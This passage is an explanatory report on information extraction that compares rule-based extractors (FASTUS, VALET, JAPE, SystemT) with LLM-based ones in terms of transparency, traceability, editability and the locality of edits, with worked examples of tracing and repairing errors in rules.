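# Transparency, editability and generalisation in rule-based and LLM-based information extraction

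## What information extraction is and how rule-based and LLM systems do it

Information extraction is the task of turning free text into structured entries, such as names, values and relations, that a program can search, count or compare. A hospital might use it to collect tumour sizes from clinical notes, and a court might use it to find the personal details in a judgment before publishing it. A rule-based extractor applies patterns that somebody has written down. A developer who finds a wrong entry can usually find the pattern that produced it and change it, but the system misses wording that the writer of the patterns did not foresee. An LLM extractor gives the text and a description of the wanted entries to a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. It handles new wording far better, but its errors are hard to explain and hard to correct without disturbing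 other outputs.

### The task

Grishman (2025), in *MUCking In, or Fifty Years in Information Extraction*, illustrates the task with two consecutive sentences: "Fred Flintstone was named CTO of Time Bank Inc. in 2031" and "The next year he got married and became CEO of Dinosaur Savings & Loan." If the user wants to know who took up which post, where and when, the system should return two entries.

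| Person | Post | Company | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred Flintstone | CTO | Time Bank Inc. | 2031 |
| Fred Flintstone | CEO | Dinosaur Savings & Loan | 2032 |

Flintstone and the two companies are entities, meaning things of a type the user specified beforehand. A relation links entities, as "is CTO of" links Flintstone to the bank. The schema lists the fields to fill and the type of value each may take, which here is a person's name, a job title, a company's name or a year. This schema has no field for marriages, so the table omits the wedding.

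Filling even these two rows takes more than copying. The system has to replace "he" with a name, treat "was named" and "became" as reports of the same kind of event, and work out that "the next year" means 2032. The last step is an example of normalisation, which converts a value into a standard form. *FASTUS*, by Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues, describes an early system of the same name that turned "20 million new Taiwan dollars" into NT$20000000. Different names for one field also have to be normalised. In *Information Extraction from Conversation Transcripts*, Kwak, Alexeeva and colleagues (2025) extracted data from interviews with American farmers and had to file both "barn capacity" and "capacity of those barns" under one heading.

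### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of extracted entries that are right, and recall is the share of true entries that the system finds. Suppose, as Hobbs and colleagues do, that a set of texts holds 100 possible answers, and that a system gives 80 answers, of which 60 are right. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

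F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. If a system should find 100 entries and returns just one, which is correct, its precision is 100% and its recall is 1%. The ordinary average of the two is 50.5%, but F1 is about 2%.

An F1 score does not show whether a system mostly adds wrong entries or misses true ones. The system in the example put 20 wrong entries into the database and left out 40 true ones, but another system with the same F1 could add 40 wrong entries and leave out 20 true ones. The answer key is also open to dispute. Hobbs and colleagues cite studies in which human annotators agreed with one another only 65–80% of the time on extraction tasks.

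### The two kinds of system, and their mixtures

FASTUS is a good example of a rule-based extractor. One of its patterns for business news consists of a company, a verb such as "set up", the phrase "joint venture", the word "with", and one or more further companies. Earlier stages group the words into names, noun groups and verb groups, so the pattern can refer to "a company" without listing every company. The system fills in an entry only where a pattern matches. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) gives a simpler rule, which finds case numbers in European Court of Human Rights decisions by looking for "no", with or without a full stop, followed by four to six digits, a slash and two to four more digits.

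To build an LLM extractor, a developer writes a description of the task and the schema, and perhaps adds a few worked examples. A program sends these to the model with each text and reads the entries from the reply. Kwak and colleagues wrote a short definition of each type of information they wanted from the farmers, with guidelines on content and format, and set the software to accept only replies in a fixed machine-readable format. Nobody listed the ways a farmer might mention a barn's capacity. The model uses its numerical parameters to connect the farmer's words to the right field. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) survey such methods, which they call generative, in *Large Language Models for Generative Information Extraction*. The model writes out the entries and need not mark them in the text, so it can also write a value that the text does not support, which is known as a hallucination.

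Purely rule-based and purely LLM-based systems are less common than this distinction suggests. Kwak and colleagues built one system of each kind for the same interviews, and both mixed methods. Their rules worked on the output of a trained neural network that labelled parts of speech, names and grammatical dependencies. Their LLM system divided each interview into topics with a hand-made keyword list, so that the word "barn" in a speaker's turn signalled a move to barn capacity or barn type. After the model replied, ordinary code checked that each value had the right type and discarded any extracted string that had no overlap with the interview. A neural network mistake may therefore cause an error in the rule-based system, just as a missing keyword may cause one in the LLM system. Kovács and colleagues instead use an LLM to write and revise the rules, then run only the rules.

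### Four properties that can come apart

People often praise rules for being "interpretable" or "controllable", and these words run together several things that matter separately.

Transparency is the degree to which a person can read how the system turns text into entries. Generalisation is correct extraction from wording, layouts or sources not seen when the system was built. The court-number rule is transparent but generalises poorly. Anyone who knows the notation can read it, but it cannot match "nos. 6210/73 and 6877/75", because an "s" separates "no" from the first number and the second number follows "and" instead of "no". LLM extractors tend to be less transparent but generalise better.

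Traceability is the ability to find which component and which words of the text produced a given entry. Readable rules do not guarantee it. FASTUS, for example, merges partial entries from different sentences into one. If the developer of such a system discarded the partial entries after merging, every pattern would still be readable, but it could be hard to tell which one had supplied a wrong product name. A record of each entry's origins, called its lineage, prevents this problem. *Improving Unstructured Data Quality via Updatable Extracted Views* (2025) notes that some rule languages produce this record as a by-product of extraction, whereas the available methods for language models only give each input word a score for its probable contribution.

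Editability is the ability to change the system's behaviour on a chosen kind of case by a deliberate edit. Traceability does not guarantee it. If the neural parser beneath a set of rules attaches a number to the wrong noun, a developer may trace the wrong entry to the parser but find no line there to correct, only weights to retrain or a fault to work around. Editability also does not require transparency, since Kwak and colleagues could adjust their LLM system by rewording the definition of a field, although they describe the model itself as a black box. Locality, the degree to which an edit leaves other outputs unchanged, is a separate property.

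Researchers use the term "transparency" in different ways. In *Transparent Machine Learning for Information Extraction*, Chiticariu, Li and Reiss (2015) count users' ability to adapt a model to new domains as part of transparency, although this is closer to editability.

### From hand-written patterns to LLMs

Research on information extraction began before the task had that name. Naomi Sager, who came to New York University in 1965, wanted to extract medical information from hospital discharge summaries, and Grishman joined her project as a programmer. Systems became comparable only with the Message Understanding Conferences, seven competitions held between 1987 and 1998 with funding from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Each group received sample texts and instructions, then ran its system unchanged on new texts, and the organisers scored the output against a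 hand-made answer key. According to Grishman, precision and recall were developed as the main measures at the second conference. The schema at that conference had ten fields, while the joint-venture task at the fifth, in 1993, had 47 and more than 40 pages of documentation.

Hand-written patterns did well in the early 1990s, in large part because they were fast. The research institute SRI had entered the 1991 competition with a system designed to interpret the whole text, which took 36 hours to process 100 messages. Its successor, FASTUS, used hand-written patterns and took less than 12 minutes. This let the developers test changes quickly, and Hobbs and colleagues report that FASTUS's F1 rose from 13.5 to 49.7 in three and a half weeks. In the official 1992 test, it reached a recall of 44% and a precision of 55%. Only one of the seventeen participants did significantly better, with a system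 that had been in development for more than five years.

Grishman's group had always begun with a full grammatical analysis, but switched to patterns for the 1995 competition. A week after the first run, recall on the training texts was 29%. It rose to 54% as the group added patterns, while precision stayed around 70%. On the unseen test texts, precision was still 70% but recall fell to 47%, as one would expect if rules applied to new wording mainly miss information rather than extract it wrongly. The results for FASTUS fit this explanation less well. When its developers tested the system on texts from a different period, recall stayed at 44% and precision fell by three points.

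Statistical learning let people build extraction systems without writing patterns by hand. People mark the correct entries in a large collection of texts, and a program learns from these labels which features of the words predict an entry. Grishman's group built name taggers this way in 1998, and a new series of evaluations from 1999 to 2008 supplied more and better labelled text. Neural networks pretrained on unlabelled text followed, and then LLMs. According to Kovács and colleagues, these developments greatly increased coverage and flexibility but moved the decision logic into parameters that are hard to audit or edit.

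Rules remain in use, especially in medicine. In *Development of the user-friendly decision aid Rule-based Evaluation and Support Tool (REST)*, Bazin, Tannier and colleagues (2025) cite a literature review in which 66% of extraction studies relied on rules alone. They recommend choosing a method for each field separately, with rules as the default. In their cancer records, three groups of expressions covered every passage that an expert had highlighted for smoking status. For physical signs, no short list of expressions covered nearly all the relevant passages, and they would consider machine learning for such fields.

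### The 2013 survey

The best-known evidence that research and practice had diverged comes from Chiticariu, Li and Reiss (2013), in *Rule-based Information Extraction is Dead! Long Live Rule-based Information Extraction Systems!* They classified 177 research papers on entity extraction from 2003 to 2012. Six used only rules, three quarters used only machine learning, and the rest combined the two. They also examined products from an analyst's list of 54 vendors and had enough evidence to classify 41. Of these, 45% were purely rule-based, 22% were hybrids and 33% used only machine learning. Among large vendors, the purely rule-based share was 67%.

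These numbers need some care because all three authors worked at IBM, one of the vendors whose products they classed as completely rule-based, and they judged products from analyst reports and sales literature, not from the code. The percentages for large vendors (67%, 17% and 17%) could come from as few as six companies. The research figure may also understate the use of rules, since Chiticariu and colleagues found that papers on hybrid systems tended to disguise their rules under names such as "seed dictionaries" or "entity type constraints". Still, a few doubtful classifications could not account for the gap between 3% and 45%.

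Their explanation is that the two communities agreed on the strengths and weaknesses of each approach but weighed them differently. They list these in a table, slightly shortened below.

| | Pros | Cons |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Easy to trace and fix the cause of errors; easy to comprehend and maintain; easy to add domain knowledge; declarative | Heuristic; tedious manual labour |
| Machine learning | Trainable; adaptable; less manual effort | Needs labelled data; needs retraining for a new domain; needs expertise to use or maintain; opaque |

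Academic papers compared systems by precision and recall on standard datasets, where every entry counts the same. A business may care much more about some entries, such as the names of executives in a search for evidence before a lawsuit. Business requirements also change. Chiticariu and colleagues imagine a customer who wants people's full names without salutations such as "Mr". The developer of a rule-based system would remove a few rules, while a machine-learning system would need to be completely retrained.

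The learned systems in this comparison were classifiers trained on labelled examples, and much of the case against them rested on that. LLMs largely do without such data. Kwak and colleagues needed only task descriptions and a handful of examples, although anyone who wants to measure an LLM extractor's precision and recall must still label some texts. Writing rules is still laborious, as it was in 2013, and Kovács and colleagues call this the main problem with rules, ahead of accuracy. LLMs are also opaque, as the classifiers were. For the customer who dislikes salutations, a developer could now add one sentence to the instructions instead of retraining the system, but would have to run it on many documents to learn whether the salutations had gone and whether anything else had changed.

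## How a rule-based extractor reaches an answer and how an error is traced

A rule-based extractor works in steps, each using the output of the one before. If the system keeps those intermediate results, a developer can trace a finished entry back to the rule and the words that produced it. The main example here is a set of 34 rules for scientific abstracts, which Freitag, Cadigan and colleagues (2022) analysed in *Accelerating Human Authorship of Information Extraction Rules* to learn how people write extraction rules. It came from a project that charted progress in solar-energy research, using about 160,000 abstracts from 1968 to 2014. The rules find what the project called claims, each of which links a measurement, such as "0.44 V", to the metric it measures, such as "open-circuit voltage".

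### From text to entry

The table shows the five steps a typical rule-based extractor takes to process "an open-circuit voltage of 0.44 V", a phrase from the solar-energy literature.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting into tokens | A string of characters | an / open-circuit / voltage / of / 0 / . / 44 / V |
| Tagging and parsing | Tokens | Tokens with parts of speech and grammatical links (the solar rules skip this step) |
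| Matching patterns | Tokens and any labels | A metric, "open-circuit voltage", and a measurement, "0.44 V" |
| Assembling relations | Separate matches | A claim that joins the metric to the measurement |
| Mapping to the schema | A claim | Metric: open-circuit voltage; value: 0.44; unit: V |

Tokens are words, numbers and punctuation marks, and every later rule depends on how the text is split into them. GATE's *JAPE*, the manual for the rule language of the GATE text-processing toolkit, gives the example of a rule that looks for "://" as a single token. This rule never matches with the toolkit's default tokeniser, which splits the string into three tokens. Similarly, the solar rules depend on "mA/cm" being split into two units with a slash between them. If it were left as one token, they would find no unit in it.

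A tagger labels each token, for instance as a noun or as part of a person's name, and a parser links words by their grammatical relations. Both are usually trained models. The solar rules used neither because their rule language, VALET, gave no access to grammar at the time, though later versions do. In *VALET*, Freitag, Cadigan and colleagues (2022) show a rule that finds people who were hired. It matches a name that the parser has marked as the object of a verb of hiring.

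The rules carry out the next two steps. This table shows the most productive part of the solar set, in the simplified form that Freitag and colleagues published.

| Rule | What it matches | Match in the example |
|---|---|---|
| quant | An optional plus or minus sign, then a number with a decimal part | 0.44 |
| unit | Any word on a list that includes Hz, nm and kcal | V |
| unitphrase | One or more units, with an optional slash and a further unit | V |
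| measurement | A quant followed by a unitphrase | 0.44 V |
| notmetricword | Any word on a list that includes "a", "an", "the", "of" and "is" | an; of |
| metricword | Any word that notmetricword does not match | open-circuit |
| metrichead | Any word on a list that includes "efficiency", "voltage" and "density" | voltage |
| metric | Any number of metricwords, then a metrichead | open-circuit voltage |
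| between | Wording that can stand between a metric and its measurement | of |
| claim | A metric, then a between, then a measurement | open-circuit voltage of 0.44 V |

Measurements are easy to recognise because numbers and units follow regular spelling patterns. Metrics are ordinary noun phrases with no such clues, so the extractor uses two hand-written lists, one of words that can end a metric and one of words that cannot occur inside it. In the example, "an" is on the second list, so the metric starts at the next word.

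The last step puts the pieces into the fields of the schema. VALET does this with a type of statement that assigns the matches of each named sub-rule to a named field. Some values also need normalising, for instance so that "percent" and "%" count as the same unit, which can be done with a lookup table.

### How authors build such rules

Freitag and colleagues had only the finished solar rules, so they inferred from the rules' structure how the rule writer had worked. The writer probably began with an anchor, a deliberately loose rule that matches any number. Many of its matches are not measurements, but nearly every claim lies close to one, so the matches indicate where to look. The writer then extended the anchor outwards, from "6" to "-6.14", and studied the words that connect numbers to metrics. The remaining work was mostly listing words that may fill a position, such as units, and words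 that may not, such as those that mark where a metric starts.

This process relies on the author's judgement and on the texts the author happens to read. Freitag and colleagues estimate that writing usable rules often takes hours, while training a model would take days or weeks. However, the curve they draw to illustrate this is notional, and they note that nobody had studied rule-writing empirically before. Both of the following errors come from the lists.

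### Tracing a wrong entry

Suppose the system reads the invented sentence "After annealing, the devices showed power conversion efficiency of 8.21%", and its list of words barred from metrics does not contain "showed". It returns a claim with the correct measurement but gives the metric as "devices showed power conversion efficiency". The claim's lineage would look like this.

| Rule | Words matched | Token positions |
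|---|---|---|
| claim | devices showed power conversion efficiency of 8.21% | 5–14 |
| – metric | devices showed power conversion efficiency | 5–9 |
| – – metricword | devices; showed; power; conversion | 5; 6; 7; 8 |
| – – metrichead | efficiency | 9 |
| – between | of | 10 |
| – measurement | 8.21% | 11–14 |
| – – quant | 8.21 | 11–13 |
| – – unitphrase | % | 14 |

The developer reads the record from the top down. The measurement is right, so the developer can skip everything under it. The metric is wrong because it starts two words too early, and the record shows that metricword matched both extra words. That rule's one-line definition accepts any word that notmetricword does not match, so the fault is in the notmetricword list. If "showed" were on the list, the metric would start at "power".

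Notmetricword does not appear in the lineage because it matched none of these words. The lineage leads the developer to metricword, whose definition they must read to finish tracing the error. This is easy with a single short definition, but it would be harder if metricword excluded the matches of six other rules, each with its own exceptions.

### Tracing a missing entry

If an abstract reports "an open-circuit voltage of 612.5 mV" but the unit list contains "V" and not "mV", the system returns nothing. There is no wrong row in the database to notice and no lineage to read, because lineage describes how an entry was produced. Somebody first has to discover the omission by reading the abstract or comparing the output with a hand-made answer key.

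The developer then has to find the sub-rule that failed first, and can do this by running the rules on the sentence one at a time.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| claim | no match |
| metric | open-circuit voltage |
| between | of |
| measurement | no match |
| quant | 612.5 |
| unitphrase | no match |
| unit | no match |

The claim failed because it lacked a measurement, the measurement failed because it lacked a unitphrase, and the unitphrase failed because it lacked a unit. The unit rule refers to no other rule, so the search for the error ends at its list. VALET's editing tool makes this search fairly quick because, when the developer clicks on a rule's name, it highlights everything in the text that the rule matches.

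Both errors arise because a word is absent from a list, but a missing entry is harder to trace than a wrong one. A wrong entry was produced by one sequence of steps, whereas any of several rules might have produced the missing entry, and each failed for its own reason. The developer has to decide which rule should have matched before asking why it did not. One fault can also mask another. The solar rules missed "an average SAR of 0.26 W/kg", a measurement of how fast a body absorbs radio energy, in an abstract from outside solar research. If "SAR" was absent from one list and "kg" from another, adding only the unit would have changed nothing.

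Database researchers have studied the same difficulty as the "why-not" question. Some of their methods start from input data that could have led to the missing answer and follow it forward to the operation that discarded it. Chiticariu, Danilevsky and colleagues (2018), in *SystemT*, state that IBM's extraction system can support automatic explanations of why an output was or was not produced, but they do not demonstrate an explanation for a missing output.

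The solar project shows how long such omissions can go unnoticed. It had no answer key, and its developers judged the rules by inspecting the output and making some spot checks. Freitag and colleagues report in the VALET paper that they trained a neural network to imitate the rules after the project had ended. They took a random sample of 30 extractions that only the network had made and judged 17 of them to be genuine claims. The sample is small, and the researchers acknowledge that their judgement may have biased the count. The count also doesn't show how many claims the rules missed altogether, because the network learned from those rules and may miss many of the same claims. Still, the rules had missed genuine claims even after being repeatedly refined on the same abstracts.

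A developer can look for gaps in a list without already knowing of a missing entry. The anchor rule finds every number, so a program can collect the words that follow numbers, sort them by frequency, and show the ones that are not yet on the unit list. In a collection that often reports millivolts, "mV" would soon appear. Freitag and colleagues simulated an author rebuilding the solar project's lists of units and metric words this way, and counted how many candidate words the author had to review to recover the claims. More elaborate rankings sometimes found more of the listed units early on than sorting by frequency did, but they did not recover more claims.

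Freitag and colleagues point out a circularity in their simulation. They took the anchor from the same rule set that served as the answer key, so it was certain to reach every claim in the key. The anchor would never lead an author to "half a volt", because that phrase contains no digits. The key was probably incomplete too. Of the ten new metric words that one ranking produced, only one was on the original list, but the rejected words included "reflectance" and "transmittance", which solar researchers do measure.

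### How rule languages record lineage

AQL, the language of IBM's SystemT, is one of the rule languages that produce lineage as a by-product. It resembles the database language SQL. Each statement defines a view, a table computed from the document or from other views. Its cells can hold spans, which are stretches of text identified by their start and end positions. *SystemT* (Chiticariu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with three views. The first contains capitalised words, the second contains last names, and the third contains every case where a capitalised word comes directly before a last name. Each row of the third view comes from one row of the first and one row of the second. The lineage of a name therefore follows from the view definitions, and the spans give the exact words.

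A JAPE rule consists of a pattern and an action. When the pattern matches, the action typically attaches a label, called an annotation, to the matched text, and later rules can use that annotation in their own patterns. The annotation's position is recorded automatically, but the name of the rule that created it is recorded only if the rule's action includes it. Most examples in the JAPE manual do include it, with code such as `rule = "JobTitle1"`, but in one example that labels surnames the action records nothing. JAPE actions can also delete annotations, according to a GATE appendix, and a grammar that deletes its temporary annotations leaves no record of the intermediate steps. Lineage is therefore a by-product of extraction for positions in the text, but the rest of it depends partly on how the rules are written.

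VALET keeps the sub-matches behind each match and lets other rules refer to them. If two rules match exactly the same words and a third rule combines their output, VALET passes on only one of the matches but keeps a pointer to the other.

*Improving Unstructured Data Quality via Updatable Extracted Views* (2025) describes a method for correcting errors in documents. A user corrects a value in the extracted table, and a program writes the correction back into the document. This requires an extractor that is strict, meaning that every value it returns appears in the document as a continuous stretch of text, and computable, meaning that it also returns the position of each value. The position is needed because a value can occur more than once. In one hospital record, the rules extracted the date 05/16/2004 at characters 216 and 2290, and the date alone was not enough to match each occurrence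 to its entry. Using the positions, the researchers converted 950 dates in 487 records to a single format. When they ran the same rules again, they got the converted dates back.

The solar rules satisfy the first requirement as long as they return the author's own words. Many useful extractors do not meet it. For example, a patient's age calculated from a date of birth is not a strict extraction, and neither is the year 2032 worked out from "the next year". The system can still record which words it started from, but the developer then has to check both the words and the calculation.

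Lineage also tends to stop at components that somebody else built. Das Sarma, Jain and Bohannon (2010), in *PROBER*, observe that extraction pipelines often combine operators from independent groups, and that describing how each one works to a lineage system is slow and error-prone. SystemT accepts trained models as components, for example to recognise names. If an entry depends on such a model, the record can show that the model labelled these words as a company, but the rules that use the model's output don't contain the reason.

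### How transparent the rules are

The ten rules in the table above are easy to read, and a reader could predict most of what they will extract. Rules are not always this transparent, because even a single rule can depend on settings outside it. The JAPE manual has a rule for a preposition followed by a place name, which matches "in Paris" but stops matching if the developer adds spaces to the list of input types at the top of the file. Word lists depend on settings too. The solar unit list includes "m" for metre, which would also match "M", the chemist's symbol for concentration, if the system ignored capitalisation.

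Rules can also conflict with one another. Chiticariu and colleagues give an example in their 2010 paper, using an eight-rule grammar for people's names and the text "we will meet Mark Scott, Howard Smith". Each rule is readable and does what its author intended, but the grammar finds three people instead of two: Mark, Scott and Howard Smith. The error arises because "Scott" is on both the list of first names and the list of last names. Under the pattern standard from which JAPE descends, only one rule may act at a given starting point. The rule that covers the most input wins, and ties go to the rule with the highest priority, then to the one that comes first in the file. Here the first-name rule wins, so the system never labels "Scott" as a last name, and the later rule for a first name followed by a last name cannot match "Mark Scott".

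The lineage of the false entry "Scott" would lead to the first-name rule, which is not at fault, and would omit the last-name rule, because that rule never acted. JAPE's developers remedied this by adding a matching style in which every matching rule acts, and a debugging option that prints the conflicts when only one rule may act. AQL avoids the problem by keeping all overlapping matches until a statement explicitly removes some of them, so the program shows where and how the choice was made. The order in which SystemT runs the statements does not affect the result. Chiticariu and colleagues designed SystemT and had reason to pick an example that favours it, but the behaviour they describe follows directly from the older standard's rules for breaking ties.

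A JAPE author can deliberately suppress a match. To match "Jones, F.W." but not "Jones, I", the author can write a second rule with a higher priority that matches the unwanted case and does nothing. If that rule wrongly blocks a match, it leaves no trace, so the manual recommends giving it a dummy annotation. Even a complete reading of the rules is not always enough to predict the output. If the annotations overlap in complicated ways, JAPE may choose between alternatives arbitrarily, depending on such things as where the data is in memory.

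When a rule depends on a tagger or parser, errors in the labels mean that a developer can read the rule and still not know when it will apply. One VALET rule set extracts cooking instructions such as "Chop the onions" by looking for an uninflected verb at the head of the sentence. If the tagger labels "Chop" as a noun, the rule finds nothing. VALET uses such labels exactly as it receives them, and Freitag and colleagues warn that rules written for one tagger or parser may do worse with another that follows different labelling conventions. The solar rules avoid this risk but require more list-making. Their list of barred words is less convenient than part-of-speech labels could have been, but when it fails the developer can open it and see what is missing.

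Similarity scores can also make an answer hard to trace. A developer who has to map many different phrases to one field can accept any phrase that is close enough to a known one, instead of listing them all. The usual method represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words used in similar contexts lie near each other. VALET has a rule type that accepts every word within a chosen distance of some examples, such as 0.8 from "writer" or "scientist". A reader can see the examples and the threshold in the rule, but not which other words fall within the threshold, and a lineage record can report that a word scored 0.79 without making clear why. Freitag and colleagues say that such features sacrifice transparency and fine-grained control. Their editing tool offers an alternative by showing the rule writer the words most similar to a chosen word. The rule writer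 ticks the suitable ones and pastes them into the rules as an ordinary list.

Zachary Lipton raises a more general objection in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), that no type of model is transparent by nature. By one definition he considers, a model is transparent if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. A long enough list of rules fails this test, and a small neural network might come closer to passing it. The 34 solar rules probably pass, leaving aside the length of the word lists. A system with several thousand rules would not, and the eight rules for names suggest that people can lose track with far fewer.

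A person can check one result without understanding the whole system. The lineage of the efficiency claim above involves about ten rules, and it would involve the same ten if the set contained three thousand others for other kinds of claim. This is a good argument that the system is traceable, but not that it is transparent in Lipton's sense. Tracing also works much better for wrong entries than for missing ones. Some tools can even use the lineage of a wrong entry to rank possible repairs, but when an entry is missing, every additional rule is another that might have matched and did not. Missing entries can also be the more common error. For every 100 true entries in Grishman's 1995 test, the system missed 53 and added about 20 wrong ones, and a lineage record could have explained only the wrong ones.

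## Repairing a rule-based extractor by editing its rules

Once a developer has traced an error to a rule, the repair may take seconds. For example, one repair adds just the word "showed" to the solar rules' list of words barred from metrics. Checking what else the edit changes takes longer, because the list applies to every abstract in the collection. A good edit fixes the errors it targets without changing other outputs, and a developer can count both the errors fixed and the other outputs changed.

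### Measuring the locality of an edit

The fix rate of an edit is the share of targeted errors it corrects. Its breakage rate is the share of previously correct outputs it makes wrong or removes. An edit is more local when its breakage rate is lower.

Suppose a test set of solar abstracts contains 100 true claims. The rules return 80 claims, 68 right and 12 wrong. In five of the wrong ones, the metric begins too early, as in "devices showed power conversion efficiency". The developer considers two repairs. One adds "showed" to the barred list. The other allows at most two words before the head of a metric ("efficiency"), which cuts the phrase to "power conversion efficiency".

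| | Bar "showed" | Allow two words before the head |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted errors fixed | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Fix rate | 80% | 100% |
| Correct claims broken | 0 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
| Breakage rate | 0% | 7.4% |
| Correct claims afterwards | 72 | 68 |
| F1 (0.76 before the edit) | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Banning the word "showed" leaves one error in place, because the sentence reads "showed improved power conversion efficiency" and "improved" is still allowed. The length limit fixes that error too, but it also cuts the first word off "incident photon-to-current conversion efficiency", which is a real metric. F1 does not reflect this damage, since it is the same before and after the length limit even though ten claims change.

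The breakage rate does not count new wrong entries where the system used to return nothing. For example, if the developer adds "in", for inches, to the unit list, the phrase "an open-circuit voltage of 0.7 in the dark" produces a voltage of 0.7 inches, but no previously correct claim has broken. Where the schema has exactly one field to fill per document, such as a patient's smoking status, an empty field can count as a correct output, and the breakage rate then includes these errors. Claims in abstracts have no natural number of correct blanks, so new wrong entries need to be counted separately.

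A breakage rate of zero on 68 claims is also weak evidence, because an edit that breaks 1% of the system's correct claims has an even chance of breaking none of 68.

### Kinds of edit and how they spread

| Edit | Direct effect | How it can affect other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Add a rule | New matches | The new matches may displace or delete those of other rules |
| Delete a rule | Fewer matches | Rules that used it lose their input, and anything it used to block comes back |
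| Narrow a rule | Fewer matches | Correct matches of the same form disappear too |
| Widen a rule | More matches | Every rule that uses it receives the extra matches, right or wrong |
| Extend a word list | More matches if the list permits words, fewer if it bars them | Every rule that uses the list changes |
| Reorder rules | A different match wins where two rules compete | Every text in which they compete may change |

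Which outputs an edit can change depends on the rule language. In AQL, editing a view can affect other views only if they refer to it, directly or through other views, so a developer can list the outputs that might change before running anything. In a language like JAPE, where one rule's match can block another rule from matching the same words, adding or reordering rules can also suppress a rule that never refers to them.

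When some rules delete other rules' matches, widening a rule can remove results and narrowing it can add them. If a rule set discards every location that overlaps an organisation, widening the organisation rules will remove any locations that overlap the new matches. Editing word lists is another common way to lose correct results. Taking "Scott" off a list of first names stops the system from extracting the surname in "Mark Scott" as a separate person, but the system may then also miss "Scott Miller". *Provenance-based dictionary refinement in information extraction* (2013) describes an extractor's results as depending on its word lists in arbitrarily complex ways, so that removing entries can remove right and wrong results together.

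Developers usually use a regression test to catch errors introduced by editing rules. They store a set of texts with their correct entries, rerun the rules on them after every edit, and check what changed. When they repair an error, they add the text that exposed it to the set, so the test will show if a later edit brings the error back. The test only catches errors in the kinds of text the set contains.

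A developer can also check a rule edit without labelled data. Apart from the arbitrary choices that JAPE sometimes makes, the same rules produce the same output on the same text. The developer can therefore run the old and new versions on all 160,000 solar abstracts and read only the claims that differ, or a sample if there are many. This largely solves the problem of small test sets, at least for texts the developer already has.

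### Using lineage to propose edits

Several different rule edits could usually fix a single wrong entry, and trying them one by one is slow. *Automatic refinement of information extraction rules* (Chiticariu, Liu and Reiss, 2013), a patent that IBM filed in 2010, describes a program that proposes edits and ranks them by their effect on labelled texts. Its example is a small rule set that links people to phone numbers. The rules find first names from a list, drop those followed by a street abbreviation (as in "James St."), and pair each remaining name with any phone number that starts within 60 characters after it. In a text that gives numbers for both Anna and James, the rules pair Anna with James's number as well as her own.

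When the developer marks this pair as wrong, the program traces the pair's lineage backwards. At each step it notes an intermediate result whose removal would also remove the pair. It could remove the pair where the rules join names to numbers, or remove "Anna" from the matches of the name list. The patent calls these high-level changes. Nobody can make them directly, because no line in the rules produces just that one match.

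The program therefore looks for concrete edits that would have the same effect, such as lowering the maximum distance from 60 characters to 50 or deleting "anna" from the list. It can make four kinds of edit:

- shorten the permitted distance between two matches
- delete words from a list
- discard a match if certain words stand next to it
- discard a match that overlaps, contains or lies inside a match of another rule.

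If a list has 1,000 names, 2^999 sets of names include "anna", and deleting any of these sets would remove the wrong pair. The program scores each name separately by how deleting it would change the results, rather than searching every set. It then considers deleting only the highest-scoring name, the top two, and so on up to a fixed limit. For distances, it scores every value in the permitted range and keeps the unbroken stretch with the highest total.

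Each edit has side effects. Deleting "anna", for example, removes every Anna in the collection. To find these effects quickly, the program records in advance which intermediate results each final output, right or wrong, depends on. It can then look up what an edit would remove without running the rules again. The program ranks edits by how many wrong outputs they remove, how many right ones they remove, and how much they complicate the rules. The developer chooses an edit from the list and the process starts again.

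Chiticariu and colleagues tested the program on 14 rules for extracting people's names, using emails from the energy company Enron. They had it make five edits in a row, each time applying the one that gave the highest F1 on the training emails, and measured the results on other emails. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right names per 100 true names | Wrong names per 100 true names |
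|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 33.5% | 84.0% | 0.479 | 84 | 167 |
| After 1 edit | 53.6% | 82.6% | 0.650 | 83 | 72 |
| After 3 edits | 65.6% | 81.7% | 0.728 | 82 | 43 |
| After 4 edits | 71.3% | 75.2% | 0.732 | 75 | 30 |
| After 5 edits | 72.7% | 74.7% | 0.737 | 75 | 28 |

Together the five edits removed about 83% of the wrong names and a net 11% of the right ones. The patent calls the loss of recall marginal, which is fair for the first edit but not for the fourth. The first edit removed more than half of the wrong names and under 2% of the right ones. For every 100 true names, the fourth removed 13 wrong names and six or seven right ones, and F1 hardly changed. A developer who wanted to avoid missing names would have stopped after the third edit.

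Recall rose from 80.8% to 81.7% with the third edit, even though the program can only narrow the rules. Presumably some of the wrong matches it removed had been blocking right ones. On news texts, F1 rose from 0.358 to 0.576 after five edits. On linking people to phone numbers, it rose only from 0.408 to 0.471, and that test set contained just 46 true pairs.

In a second experiment, two professional rule developers had an hour to improve the same name rules by hand. Both began with the edit that the program ranked first, which discards any candidate name that lies inside a longer one. One of them made nine edits and raised F1 from 49.8 to 79.4. All but one of the experts' edits were among the program's top twelve suggestions, but the experts were only allowed to make the kinds of edit that the program can make, which made agreement more likely. The program produced its first list in about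 two minutes, while the experts reported spending three to fifteen minutes on each edit.

One of the experts' edits, discarding people who overlap with organisations, raised precision by 0.6 points but lowered recall by 1.6 points, so F1 fell from 78.4 to 78.0. The program had ranked this edit third in its first list and first in its second. Both the experts and the program worked from the training emails, where the edit presumably looked better than it did on the test emails.

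The program cannot repair a missing entry. The original rules had no pattern for middle initials, so they extracted "James" from "James A. Smith". One of the program's suggestions was to discard names directly followed by an initial. This removes "James" but still leaves James A. Smith out of the database. The right repair is a new rule for names with middle initials, which a developer has to think of. Chiticariu and colleagues point out that one of the program's suggestions might give the developer the idea.

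### Adapting generic rules to a domain

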